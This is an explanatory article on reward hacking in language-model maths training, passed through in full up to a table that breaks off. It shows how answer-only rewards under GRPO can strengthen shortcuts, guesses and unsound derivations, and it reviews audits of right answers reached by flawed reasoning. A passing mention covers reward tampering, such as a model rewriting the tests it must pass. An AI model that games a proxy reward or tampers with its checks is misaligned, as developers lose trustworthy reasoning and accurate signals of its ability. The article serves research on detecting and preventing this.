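# Reward hacking through shortcuts in language-model reasoning: how rewarding only the answer can reward the wrong solution

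## What is an outcome-only reward, and what is a wrong path to a right answer?

In machine learning, reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a training measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted. A language model learning mathematics can do this in a way that is easy to overlook, by writing a wrong solution that ends in the right answer, which the marking program correctly accepts. Researchers often trace this to the outcome-only reward, a training reward that depends only on the final answer.

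A language model writes text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every piece that could come next. Given a mathematics problem, most current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then state a final answer. Developers train models to do this partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over all the responses it might write.

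### How training on answers works

When a program can check the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one group trained a family of open models. For mathematics, the group used 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 7,500 competition problems from MATH, two public collections with known answers.

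In a typical round of training, the policy receives a problem and writes several responses. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference answer, without assessing the reasoning. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. (The Tülu developers used 10 for a match, a value they chose after pilot experiments.) The algorithm then uses these rewards to update the policy, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

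The Chinese company DeepSeek used this procedure at large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In every training step, its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. It had to put its mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules could check them. A second reward covered formatting, including whether the reasoning was between the right tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The developers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also chose not to score these tasks with a trained neural network, because they had observed that such scorers are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

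The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so the procedure worked very well by its own measure. RLVR has since become a standard part of how developers train language models (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*).

### The advantage, with four responses

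DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores each response against the other responses to the same problem, and the resulting number is the advantage. If the policy writes G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the value of a response relative to its peers. A positive advantage means that the update pushes the response's probability up, and a negative one means that it pushes the probability down. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability, and it penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

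Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the policy writes four responses.

| What the response does | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Cancels the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Halves top and bottom repeatedly, but misses one halving of the bottom | 1/8 | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) also raises: if one divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared distances, the advantages shrink to about ±0.87. Their signs stay the same. Had only one of the four responses been right, it would have received about +1.73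 and the others about −0.58. Had all four been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the advantages would have given the policy nothing to learn from. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the program does not divide by zero.)

Cancelling the 6s is invalid arithmetic, but it receives the same advantage as dividing by 16. The response that halves the numerator and denominator uses a valid method but makes one slip, and it receives the same advantage as the guess. Which method the policy will favour in the long run depends on how often each method succeeds across the whole training set.

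### Sound derivations, false positives and shortcuts

A sound derivation is a solution whose steps establish the answer. For example, 16/64 reduces to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, because dividing both by the same number keeps the fraction's value. In longer solutions, soundness comes in degrees, which makes it harder to measure. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade proofs on a three-value scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

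A false positive is a response with the right final answer and an unsound solution. A stock example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes as a case of numerical coincidence. The answer is right only because of the particular digits, since striking out a digit is not division. The paper also includes milder cases. In one, a solver computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the error does not affect the answer. In another, a solver divides an equation by x without checking that x is not zero, and x turns out to be 2. Many teachers would accept this last solution with a note, so any count of false positives will depend a good deal on how strict the marker is.

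Work on RLVR also uses "false positive" in a different sense. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases where the checking program accepts an incorrect answer. A better program can fix that, but even a perfect checker would accept the bad solution to 16/64, because its answer, 1/4, is correct.

A shortcut is a way of reaching the answer that relies on a correlation in the training problems and fails when that correlation breaks. The idea predates RLVR. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same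 layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

Digit-cancelling could become a shortcut in the same way. It happens to give the right result for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a training set contained only those four fractions, digit-cancelling would earn the same reward as real division every time. The trained model might then turn 13/34 into 1/4 by cancelling the 3s, which is wrong.

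Researchers look for false positives and shortcuts in different ways. To find a false positive, someone has to read the solution. A shortcut is a habit the model applies across many problems, so researchers look for one by changing the problems and checking whether accuracy drops. A false positive can be a lucky accident that never recurs, so finding one is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

### Unexpected methods and misleading explanations

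A solution can be unusual and still be sound. A student who completes the square where the textbook uses the quadratic formula has done nothing wrong, and the same goes for a model. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines solution hacking as getting the right answer by replacing the step that a problem tests with guessing, search or recall. Under this definition, a solution may use any method that experts would accept for the problem, even if it differs from the reference solution.

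Whether a technique is a hack depends on how the solution uses it. Trying candidate roots is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the candidates cover every possibility. Recalling a likely answer and checking it against one condition is a hack if other candidates remain possible. A model may cite an established theorem, but it may not assert a formula as "known" at the step where the problem asks the model to derive it.

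The definition of solution hacking is open to dispute at the edges, as one of Ren and colleagues' examples shows. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because a local search replaced the number-theoretic derivation they expected. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so if the primality tests were right, the match proves the answer and the solution is sound, even if it avoids the skill the problem-setter had in mind. Solution hacking, at least as Ren and colleagues apply the term, is therefore a wider category than the false positive, and the rate of one can't be used as the rate of the other.

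A chain of thought can be sound without showing how the model reached its answer. A model might recall 1/4 from memory before it writes anything, then write out the textbook division by 16. That solution is sound, but it played no part in producing the answer. Conversely, a response that cancels the 6s may accurately record a bad method. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning that causally affects the answer from reasoning that an outside reader could use to verify it, and they point out that a chain of thought can have either property without the other. Checking a solution for errors therefore tests whether it is sound but doesn't show how the model got the answer.

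### Why this counts as reward hacking

The designers want sound reasoning but reward right answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes reward hacking in terms of two quantities: the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and a proxy reward that stands in for it during training. Suppose a designer values a correct and sound response at 1 and any other response at 0. The response that divides by 16 has a proxy reward and a true value of 1, while the one that cancels the 6s has a proxy reward of 1 but a true value of 0. In the survey's terms, the two responses belong to the same equivalence class because they receive the same reward.

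Developers usually need more from a model than right answers. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek call the final-answer reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. They add that many theorem-proving tasks have no final answer to check, so the derivation itself is what the developer needs. In a few uses only the answer matters, but even then the developer wants right answers on new problems, where a shortcut can fail.

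Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. A single false positive from a trained model is not enough to show this, because the model may have made the same mistake just as often before training. They also report a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy must worsen expected performance on the true objective. Training that taught a model a lot of sound reasoning and a few shortcuts could meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

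None of this interferes with the checking program. With 16/64, the checker compared 1/4 with 1/4 and correctly reported a match. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward tampering" only for cases where a system improperly influences the reward process itself, either by changing the reward function or by corrupting the information it receives. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests it has to pass. They don't count merely "gaming" a reward function as tampering, but they use "reward hacking" for getting unintended reward for any reason. Tighter security around the checker would stop a model from rewriting tests, but not from cancelling the 6s.

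An alternative is a process reward, which depends on the quality of the steps. It often comes from a process reward model, a trained model that scores each step separately, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. This model's scores are also a proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, so whether it removes shortcuts has to be tested.

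## Why can a reward for the answer strengthen a bad solution path?

Rewarding only the answer strengthens a bad solution path if that path reaches the right answer more often than the alternatives do. It can also strengthen a bad path that succeeds only as often as a good one, if the bad path starts out more common. A hypothetical policy with two or three kinds of response can illustrate both effects.

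### A shortcut that succeeds more often

Suppose that a policy attempts a sound derivation in a share p of its responses and takes a shortcut in the rest. The attempts end in the right answer with probability a, which can be well below 1, because a valid method leaves plenty of room for slips. The shortcut ends in the right answer with probability b. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is

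J = pa + (1 − p)b

A language model doesn't hold p as a number that training can adjust directly. It computes unbounded scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities, so it makes more sense to follow the log-odds of p, which is log(p/(1 − p)). Raising the log-odds by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and raising p changes the average reward at a rate of a − b. The gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the expected update, is therefore

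dJ/d(log-odds) = p(1 − p)(a − b)

The factor p(1 − p) is positive whenever the policy uses both paths, so the sound path becomes more likely only if a exceeds b. Soundness therefore affects the update only through the success rate.

If p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the policy tries each path half the time, the derivations usually contain a slip, and the shortcut usually works. The average reward is 0.55 and the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125, so the update moves the policy towards the shortcut. GRPO also favours the shortcut. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5, so the expected advantage of an attempted derivation is (0.3 − 0.55)/0.5, or about −0.5, and that of a shortcut is about +0.5. Derivations that reach the right answer still get an advantage of about +0.9, but the 70% that fail each get about −1.1.

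*FaithRL* (2026) describes a double bias in which rewarding only the answer reinforces lucky guesses and discourages good reasoning that ends in a calculation error.

Suppose the correlation that the shortcut relies on does not hold on new problems, so b falls to 0.1 while a stays at 0.3. As training lowers p, accuracy rises on the training problems and falls on the new ones.

| Share of attempted derivations (p) | Average training reward | Accuracy on new problems |
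|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| near 0 | near 0.80 | near 0.10 |

A developer who watched only the training reward would see steady progress. A policy that always attempted the derivation would score 0.3 on both sets of problems. That is much lower than the shortcut policy's score in training, but three times its score afterwards.

The example holds a and b fixed, but they change during real training. Flawless derivations get positive advantages and those with slips get negative ones, so the policy may also learn to make fewer slips. If a rises above 0.8 while the policy still attempts derivations fairly often, the gradient changes sign and starts to favor the sound path. The outcome therefore depends on whether the policy gets better at the valid method before it stops using that method.

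Guessing is the simplest shortcut to put numbers on. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split a policy's chance of a right answer into a part from reasoning and a part from everything else:

P(right answer) = p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

Here p_r is the chance of getting the answer by reasoning, and p_g is the chance of getting it some other way when reasoning fails. On a four-option question, random guessing makes p_g equal to 1/4, so a group of 16 responses would contain about four right answers without any reasoning. If only one of the 16 responses is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whether the answer was guessed or derived. In a group where half the responses are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.

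They also sorted the answers in the MATH training set by form and found that about 56% belong to types with a limited range, such as small whole numbers and simple fractions. But by their hit rates for each type, a blind guess of the right type would succeed on only about 1.5% of the problems overall. Guessing matters more on hard problems. For example, if the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, a blind guess has a 1 in 21 chance of being right. If the policy reaches that answer by reasoning only 1% of the time and guesses otherwise, more than four-fifths of its right answers will be guesses.

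Wang, Basu and colleagues propose a fix that gives every right answer the same advantage, however rare right answers are in the group. In a model with half a billion parameters, it raised the average score on eight mathematics tests to 36.61, from 34.24 with ordinary GRPO, but lowered the score on one of them, MATH-500, from 56.6 to 53.6. The fix still gives a correct guess and a correct derivation equal credit, so a higher score doesn't show that the model guessed less.

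### Two paths that succeed equally often

In the two-path example, the gradient is zero when the sound path succeeds as often as the shortcut (a = b). This changes once some responses fail and each path has its own logit, so equal success does not necessarily keep the sound path safe.

Suppose the policy uses a sound path with probability 0.1, a shortcut with probability 0.4 and a failing path with probability 0.5. The sound path and the shortcut always give the right answer on the training problems, so the average reward is 0.5. The expected gradient on each path's logit is the path's probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

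| Path | Probability | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Shortcut | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Failing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 |

Every right answer gets the same advantage, but the policy writes four shortcuts for every sound solution, so the shortcut collects four times as much reinforcement and extends its lead. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would double all three pushes and leave their proportions unchanged.)

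At first, both successful paths gain probability and the failing one loses it. But a path's probability rises only if its push is larger than the average push, weighted by how often the policy uses each path. When the probabilities are roughly 0.11, 0.60 and 0.29, the pushes are about 0.03, 0.17 and −0.21, and the weighted average is about 0.05. The sound path's push of 0.03 is now below the average, so its probability starts to fall, even though every sound solution the policy wrote was right and received a positive advantage.

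Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Under GRPO, the expected change in the log of the ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so the more common solution's lead grows, and grows faster as the gap widens. They also prove that once a policy puts all its probability on right answers, the reward does not depend on how that probability is divided among them. A policy that always cancels digits and one that always divides properly are therefore equally optimal if both are always right in training.

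Recovery gets harder as the sound path gets rarer, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. With 16 responses to a problem, a path with probability 0.1 has an 81% chance of appearing at least once, while a path with probability 0.01 has a 15% chance.

Lochab and colleagues checked the mechanism in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. Training concentrated probability on whichever correct output was initially most likely. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in sampling determined which one training favored. They focus on the loss of variety among correct solutions, but their proof depends only on the rewards, so it also applies when one of the "correct" solutions is a shortcut. They left out the penalty that many developers apply for drifting from a reference model, which would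 work against this concentration.

These calculations treat the types of path as independent, but a real model uses the same parameters to produce every response. An update that reinforces a shortcut might therefore also improve or damage the algebra that sound derivations need. The examples show the direction of the reward's effect when there is no such spillover, so they can't predict what will happen to a particular model.

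A rising success rate is weak evidence of better reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO settles at a success rate above the reference model's. But in the three-path example, the sound path's share of the right answers drops from 20% to about 15% even as the success rate climbs from 0.50 to 0.71.

### When answer rewards favour correct reasoning

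Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use nearly the same algebra as the two-path example but reach an optimistic conclusion. They divide responses by whether the chain of thought is correct. A correct chain leads to the right answer with probability α, and an incorrect one with probability β. Their central assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β. They justify it by the knowledge and logic a model picks up in pre-training, the earlier stage when it learns to predict large amounts of text.

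They also assume that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. If p_c is the probability of a correct chain and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages approach

correct chain: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

incorrect chain: −p_c(α − β)/σ

With p_c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the expected advantage is about +1.0 for correct chains and −0.43 for incorrect ones. The theorem is that the expected advantage is positive for correct chains and negative for incorrect ones, so training steadily makes correct chains more likely. Wen and colleagues add that the process may reinforce itself, since α should rise and β should fall as the model improves.

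The first worked example reverses the inequality in the same formula. If incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer more often than correct reasoning does, the signs flip and training favours the incorrect reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, because a pre-trained model may have biases or false beliefs that lead to right answers. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) splits the reward in a similar way and points out that incorrect reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer when a question has only a few options.

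How likely the assumption is to fail depends on what counts as a correct chain. Wen and colleagues require "necessary and accurate logics that lead to the ground truth". A strict reading makes α close to 1 almost by definition, so the assumption holds whenever some incorrect chains end in wrong answers. But it also puts very different responses in the "incorrect" class, including successful shortcuts, hopeless guesses and otherwise valid derivations with one error.

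In the first example, p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.8. Flawless derivations make up 15% of all responses and are always right, so α = 1. Of the other 85%, a little under half are right, all of them shortcuts, so β is about 0.47. Since α is well above β, the Logic Prior holds, and the theorem predicts that flawless derivations will become more common. But the gradient was −0.125, so the policy attempts fewer derivations of any kind. If the rate of slips stays the same, flawless derivations also become rarer.

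The proof has a gap in its last step, which infers a rising probability from a positive expected advantage. That inference holds when the policy makes a single choice between correct and incorrect chains. It can fail when the probability of a flawless derivation rises and falls with that of failed attempts at the same method, or when the derivation competes with a more common shortcut, as in the three-path example. There, α was 1 and β was about 0.44, but the sound path still became less likely. Training may reduce the errors that cause the failed attempts, in which case the prediction could still come true.

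The theorem gives a good reason to expect answer rewards to help when unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, and Wen and colleagues also report experiments in which reasoning improved. But the theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut growing alongside correct reasoning, or faster than it. Wen and colleagues say that it covers only the optimisation process and guarantees nothing about new problems.

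### Incomplete rewards and tied policies

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, sets aside how training proceeds and looks at which policies are optimal for a given reward. He splits the reward that a designer really wants into two parts, the one used in training and a missing one:

R_true = R_train + R_missing

For mathematics, R_train could be 1 for a right answer and R_missing a further 0.5 for valid reasoning. If a shortcut and a derivation are both always right, each earns 1 in training, so both are optimal there. Under the true reward, the shortcut earns 1 and the derivation earns 1.5.

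Xu proves that a policy can be optimal under the training reward but strictly worse than another policy under the true reward. This happens when the policy sometimes reaches a point where another choice is equally good under the training reward but would do better on the part of the true reward that the training reward leaves out. He calls this the "clever slacker" problem. One of his examples is a model that retrieves or guesses an answer and then writes a plausible derivation for it.

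The "cliff" in the title is the sudden jump in the best policy that can happen when something breaks the tie. Even a tiny change to the reward can make one of the tied policies the only optimal one. A bonus of 0.01 for valid steps would be enough to make the derivation the only optimum, but the same bonus for brevity would favour the shorter path, which may well be the shortcut.

Xu notes that when several policies are optimal, the penalty for drifting from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) steers training towards the one closest to that model. If the base model used the shortcut four times as often as the sound path, and both always give the right answer, the best policy under the penalty keeps that ratio. The penalty prevents the runaway growth that Lochab and colleagues describe, but it also preserves any preference the base model had for the shortcut.

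Even a small difference in accuracy breaks an exact tie. If the derivation works on every training problem and the shortcut works on 99% of them, only the derivation is optimal. But this may not help much in practice. When the policy attempts the derivation 10% of the time, the gradient towards it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009, less than a hundredth as strong as the gradient towards the shortcut in the first example. An analysis of optimal policies doesn't cover how long training would take to shift the policy to the derivation, or whether that would happen before the developer stopped training.

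### Chen and colleagues' argument that shortcuts are easier to learn

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, try to explain why training would settle on a shortcut when a sound method is also available. They describe each problem as a mixture of a causal feature C, a shortcut feature S and irrelevant noise. C is the logical structure needed to derive the answer, and it stays the same if someone rewords the problem. S is a pattern that correlates with the answer only in the training problems, such as a particular variable name or sentence length.

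Digit-cancelling fits this scheme. Suppose the training set contains only the four fractions where it gives the right answer, such as 16/64. Then S is the result of striking out the shared digit, and C is the relation between the numerator, the denominator and their common factors.

The argument assumes that S screens off C from the reward on the training problems (R ⊥ C | S), meaning that once you know S, learning C doesn't help you predict the reward. It also assumes that this no longer holds on new problems, where C becomes necessary.

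The other assumption is that S is much easier to learn than C. Chen and colleagues measure difficulty by the fewest examples a model with random initial parameters would need to learn the feature to a given accuracy. They argue that shortcuts usually depend on shallow cues, whereas real reasoning has to combine several steps.

Theorem 1 concerns the model's internal representation Z, meaning the information it extracts from the problem. Under the two assumptions, Chen and colleagues conclude that training on answers "admits" a representation that depends only on the shortcut and is still good enough for the reward. For such a representation,

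I(Z; C | S) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about C once S is known. A value of zero means that the representation contains no information about the logical structure beyond what the shortcut provides. If the representation only approximately follows S, the value is small instead of zero.

In the proof, S screens off C, so a representation built from S alone can predict the training reward about as well as any other. Representations that also include C get a similar reward but are harder to learn, so optimisation favours those built from S alone, which contain no information about C beyond what S provides.

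### What Theorem 1 adds to its assumptions

Two of those three steps follow almost immediately from the definitions. If S contains everything relevant to the reward, a representation made from S will be sufficient. If Z is a function of S, Z can't contain any information about C that S doesn't, whatever the training method.

The first step also has a technical weakness. R records whether the model's answer was right, so predicting R is a different task from producing the answer. If a model reduces every training fraction correctly by proper division, its reward is always 1. A constant is independent of everything, so R ⊥ C | S holds for this model too, even though it takes no shortcut. The assumption would support the argument better if it were about the correct answer, as in the digit-cancelling example, where S is enough to produce that answer.

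In the middle step of their argument, Chen and colleagues infer that training favours what is easier to learn. They cite earlier work suggesting that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and they express this tendency as an objective that trades information about the reward against information kept about the problem. But they call the objective a conceptual surrogate, since nobody trains the model on it directly, and they don't follow the updates of any actual training algorithm.

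Chen and colleagues also measure difficulty from the wrong starting point for this purpose, a model with random parameters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally starts from a pre-trained model, which may already be able to reduce a fraction. For that model, the sound method could be as easy to reach as the shortcut. In their experiment, the shortcut is a standard rule that the model has memorised, such as the usual order of operations. They put the difficulty of retrieving it at about zero, which makes sense for a pre-trained model but hardly for one with random parameters.

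Theorem 1 shows that a shortcut solution exists, but doesn't prove that training reaches it. The word "admits" is accurate, but Chen and colleagues go further when they introduce the theorem as establishing the "inevitability" of collapse onto shortcuts. Under the same assumptions, a representation that includes both S and C can also earn full reward.

Proving where training ends up requires a much more detailed model. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a toy task. The transformer receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. The reward depends only on this final answer. One solution moves straight along the chain. Another moves back and forth until it happens to reach the end, and it can earn almost the same reward.

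Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training a very simple one-layer network finds the direct walk if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The learned method then also works on longer walks. Without those easy examples, even an exponentially long training run leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the toy task has no shortcut that works. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a network of fixed depth can't solve every version of the task in one step, and the wandering solution is slow but valid. The result shows that training can still lead to a good solution when several solutions earn the reward, and that whether it does can depend on the choice of training problems.

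### The coverage bound

Theorem 2 is about what happens on new problems once a model relies on the shortcut. Chen and colleagues write η for semantic coverage, which they explain informally as "the portion of the reasoning space where the training shortcuts hold true". On the remaining 1 − η, the shortcut misleads the model, and its average loss there is at least some positive number δ. The loss on new problems is therefore at least

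(1 − η)δ

Suppose that the loss is the error rate, that the shortcut holds on 80% of new problems, and that on the rest the model does no better than choosing at random from four options. Then η = 0.8 and δ = 0.75, so the model gets at least 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of the new problems wrong. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so it is the same for ten thousand examples as for ten million of the same kind. Chen and colleagues use this to argue that more data alone won't fix faulty reasoning.

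The bound is correct under the informal meaning of η, but the proof assumes most of the conclusion. It starts from a model whose predictions all depend only on S. Such a model will fail where S is misleading, and the formula adds up those failures. If a model used the shortcut in only a third of its responses and always reasoned soundly in the others, the guaranteed error would also fall to a third of its value, or 5% in this example. Theorem 2 therefore can't show that a real model relies on a shortcut. Showing that requires separate evidence.

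The formal definition of η causes a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues group problems that require the same reasoning, and count a group as covered if the training set contains at least one example whose shortcut feature "is not spurious" for that group. η is the total weight of the covered groups.

Digit-cancelling shows how far this can be from the informal meaning. There are 360 fractions below 1 in which both numbers have two non-zero digits and the last digit of the numerator equals the first digit of the denominator. Cancelling the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them, the same four as in the training set. Informally, η is 4/360, or about 0.011. Cancelling is always wrong on the others, so δ = 1 and the bound gives an error rate of at least 98.9%, which matches the actual rate.

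Under the formal definition, all 360 fractions belong to one group, because reducing any of them takes the same reasoning. If one training example on which cancelling works is enough to cover the group, then η = 1 and the bound guarantees only that the error is at least zero. If the shortcut has to work for the whole group, then η = 0, and even the four fractions on which cancelling works count as failures. Neither reading gives 0.011, so making the theorem match its explanation would require defining η directly as the share of new problems on which the learned shortcut gives the right answer.

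The definition also makes it hard to see which kind of data would help. Chen and colleagues recommend adding counterfactual examples, which separate the shortcut from the real reasoning. One such example is 13/34, where cancelling fails. Adding it helps because S then no longer screens off C in training, so the theorem's premise fails. It doesn't raise η in the informal sense, because it doesn't widen the range of problems on which cancelling works. In the two-path example, adding such fractions lowers b. If cancelling failed on half of the training fractions, b would drop from 1 to 0.5, and the reward would favour proper division once the policy could do it correctly more than half the time.

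## How often do right answers come with unsound solutions?

Rewarding the answer can reinforce an unsound solution only if the model writes one, so it matters how common these solutions are. Several research teams have checked solutions by hand or with a language model. They estimate that anywhere from under a tenth to about nine-tenths of right answers come with unsound solutions. The audits used different problems, models and marking standards, so there is no single figure for how often this happens.

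### Six kinds of false positive

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* studies Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning for 200 steps, using a reward based only on the final answer. The trained model answered 170 questions from four collections of mathematics problems four times each, for a total of 680 responses.

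Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with undergraduate degrees and substantial training in advanced mathematics then judged the responses and sorted the false positives by type. They could use search engines and language models, and they dropped five questions they could not assess.

| Kind of false positive | Cases | Illustration |
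|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is always even |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Loses the imaginary part of a number when the question asks only for the real part |
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without requiring x to be positive, but the solution is positive anyway |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
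| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Miracle step | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the right value, x = 73, in the next step |

The researchers suspect that miracle steps come from memorised answers, and they ran a separate probe to test this.

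One of the model's real solutions reached the right answer by luck. The question gives the point reached after six rounds of a process and asks for the starting point. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The model counted each of these three moves as a whole round, so it undid six moves, which is only two rounds. But two rounds bring any point back to where it began, so undoing two gives the same point as undoing six.

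The six counts add up to 131. In another table, which compares human and machine verdicts on 403 responses from the same model, apparently the ones with right answers, humans found 152 false positives. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the false-positive rate is 33% by the first count and 38% by the second.

Not all of these errors are serious. Without the neglected preconditions, which are the largest group, and the irrelevant errors, 82 cases remain, or about 20% of the 403.

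The human verdicts also vary a lot between problem sets. Pooling them with verdicts on a second version of the model, which had a different reward, gives false-positive rates of 14% on MATH-500, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench. MATH-500 is the easiest of these, but the rate doesn't always rise with difficulty, since it is higher on the AMC than on the AIME, which is a harder competition.

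The researchers used Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge for their larger experiments. Across both versions of the model, Gemini flagged 388 responses as false positives, but the humans considered 93 of those sound. These figures seem to contradict the researchers' description of Gemini as making "very few spurious accusations". The reported precision of 98% doesn't measure false accusations, because it is the share of responses passed by Gemini that the humans also passed. On the answer-trained model alone, Gemini's judgments would give a false-positive rate of 46%, compared with 38% from the humans' judgments.

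The researchers also tested whether larger models make the same mistakes. They picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. Four stronger models answered each question once, and human annotators marked the results.

| Model | Right answers | With an unsound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
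| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates don't apply to ordinary problems, because every question was chosen to be hard for the small model and to have an answer that bad reasoning could reach. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they may have marked some down only for leaving out steps.

One problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers (a, b) that satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. A sound solution can use the fact that x + y is at least 2√(xy) for positive x and y, with equality only when x = y. Applied to each bracket, this shows that the left side is at least 2√(2a) × 4√b × 2√(2ab), which equals 32ab. The equation therefore holds only when 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only solution is a = 1/2, b = 1. Claude found this pair by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and concluded that there were no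 others. Its answer of "one" was right, but it had not proved that no other pair works. GPT-5 made a much smaller error on the same problem by overlooking a possible zero denominator while simplifying.

### Olympiad problems and inequalities

Stricter marking and harder problems give higher rates of unsound solutions among right answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected 204 competition problems, 146 of which have a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both open models trained with answer rewards, supplied the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

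| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right and sound |
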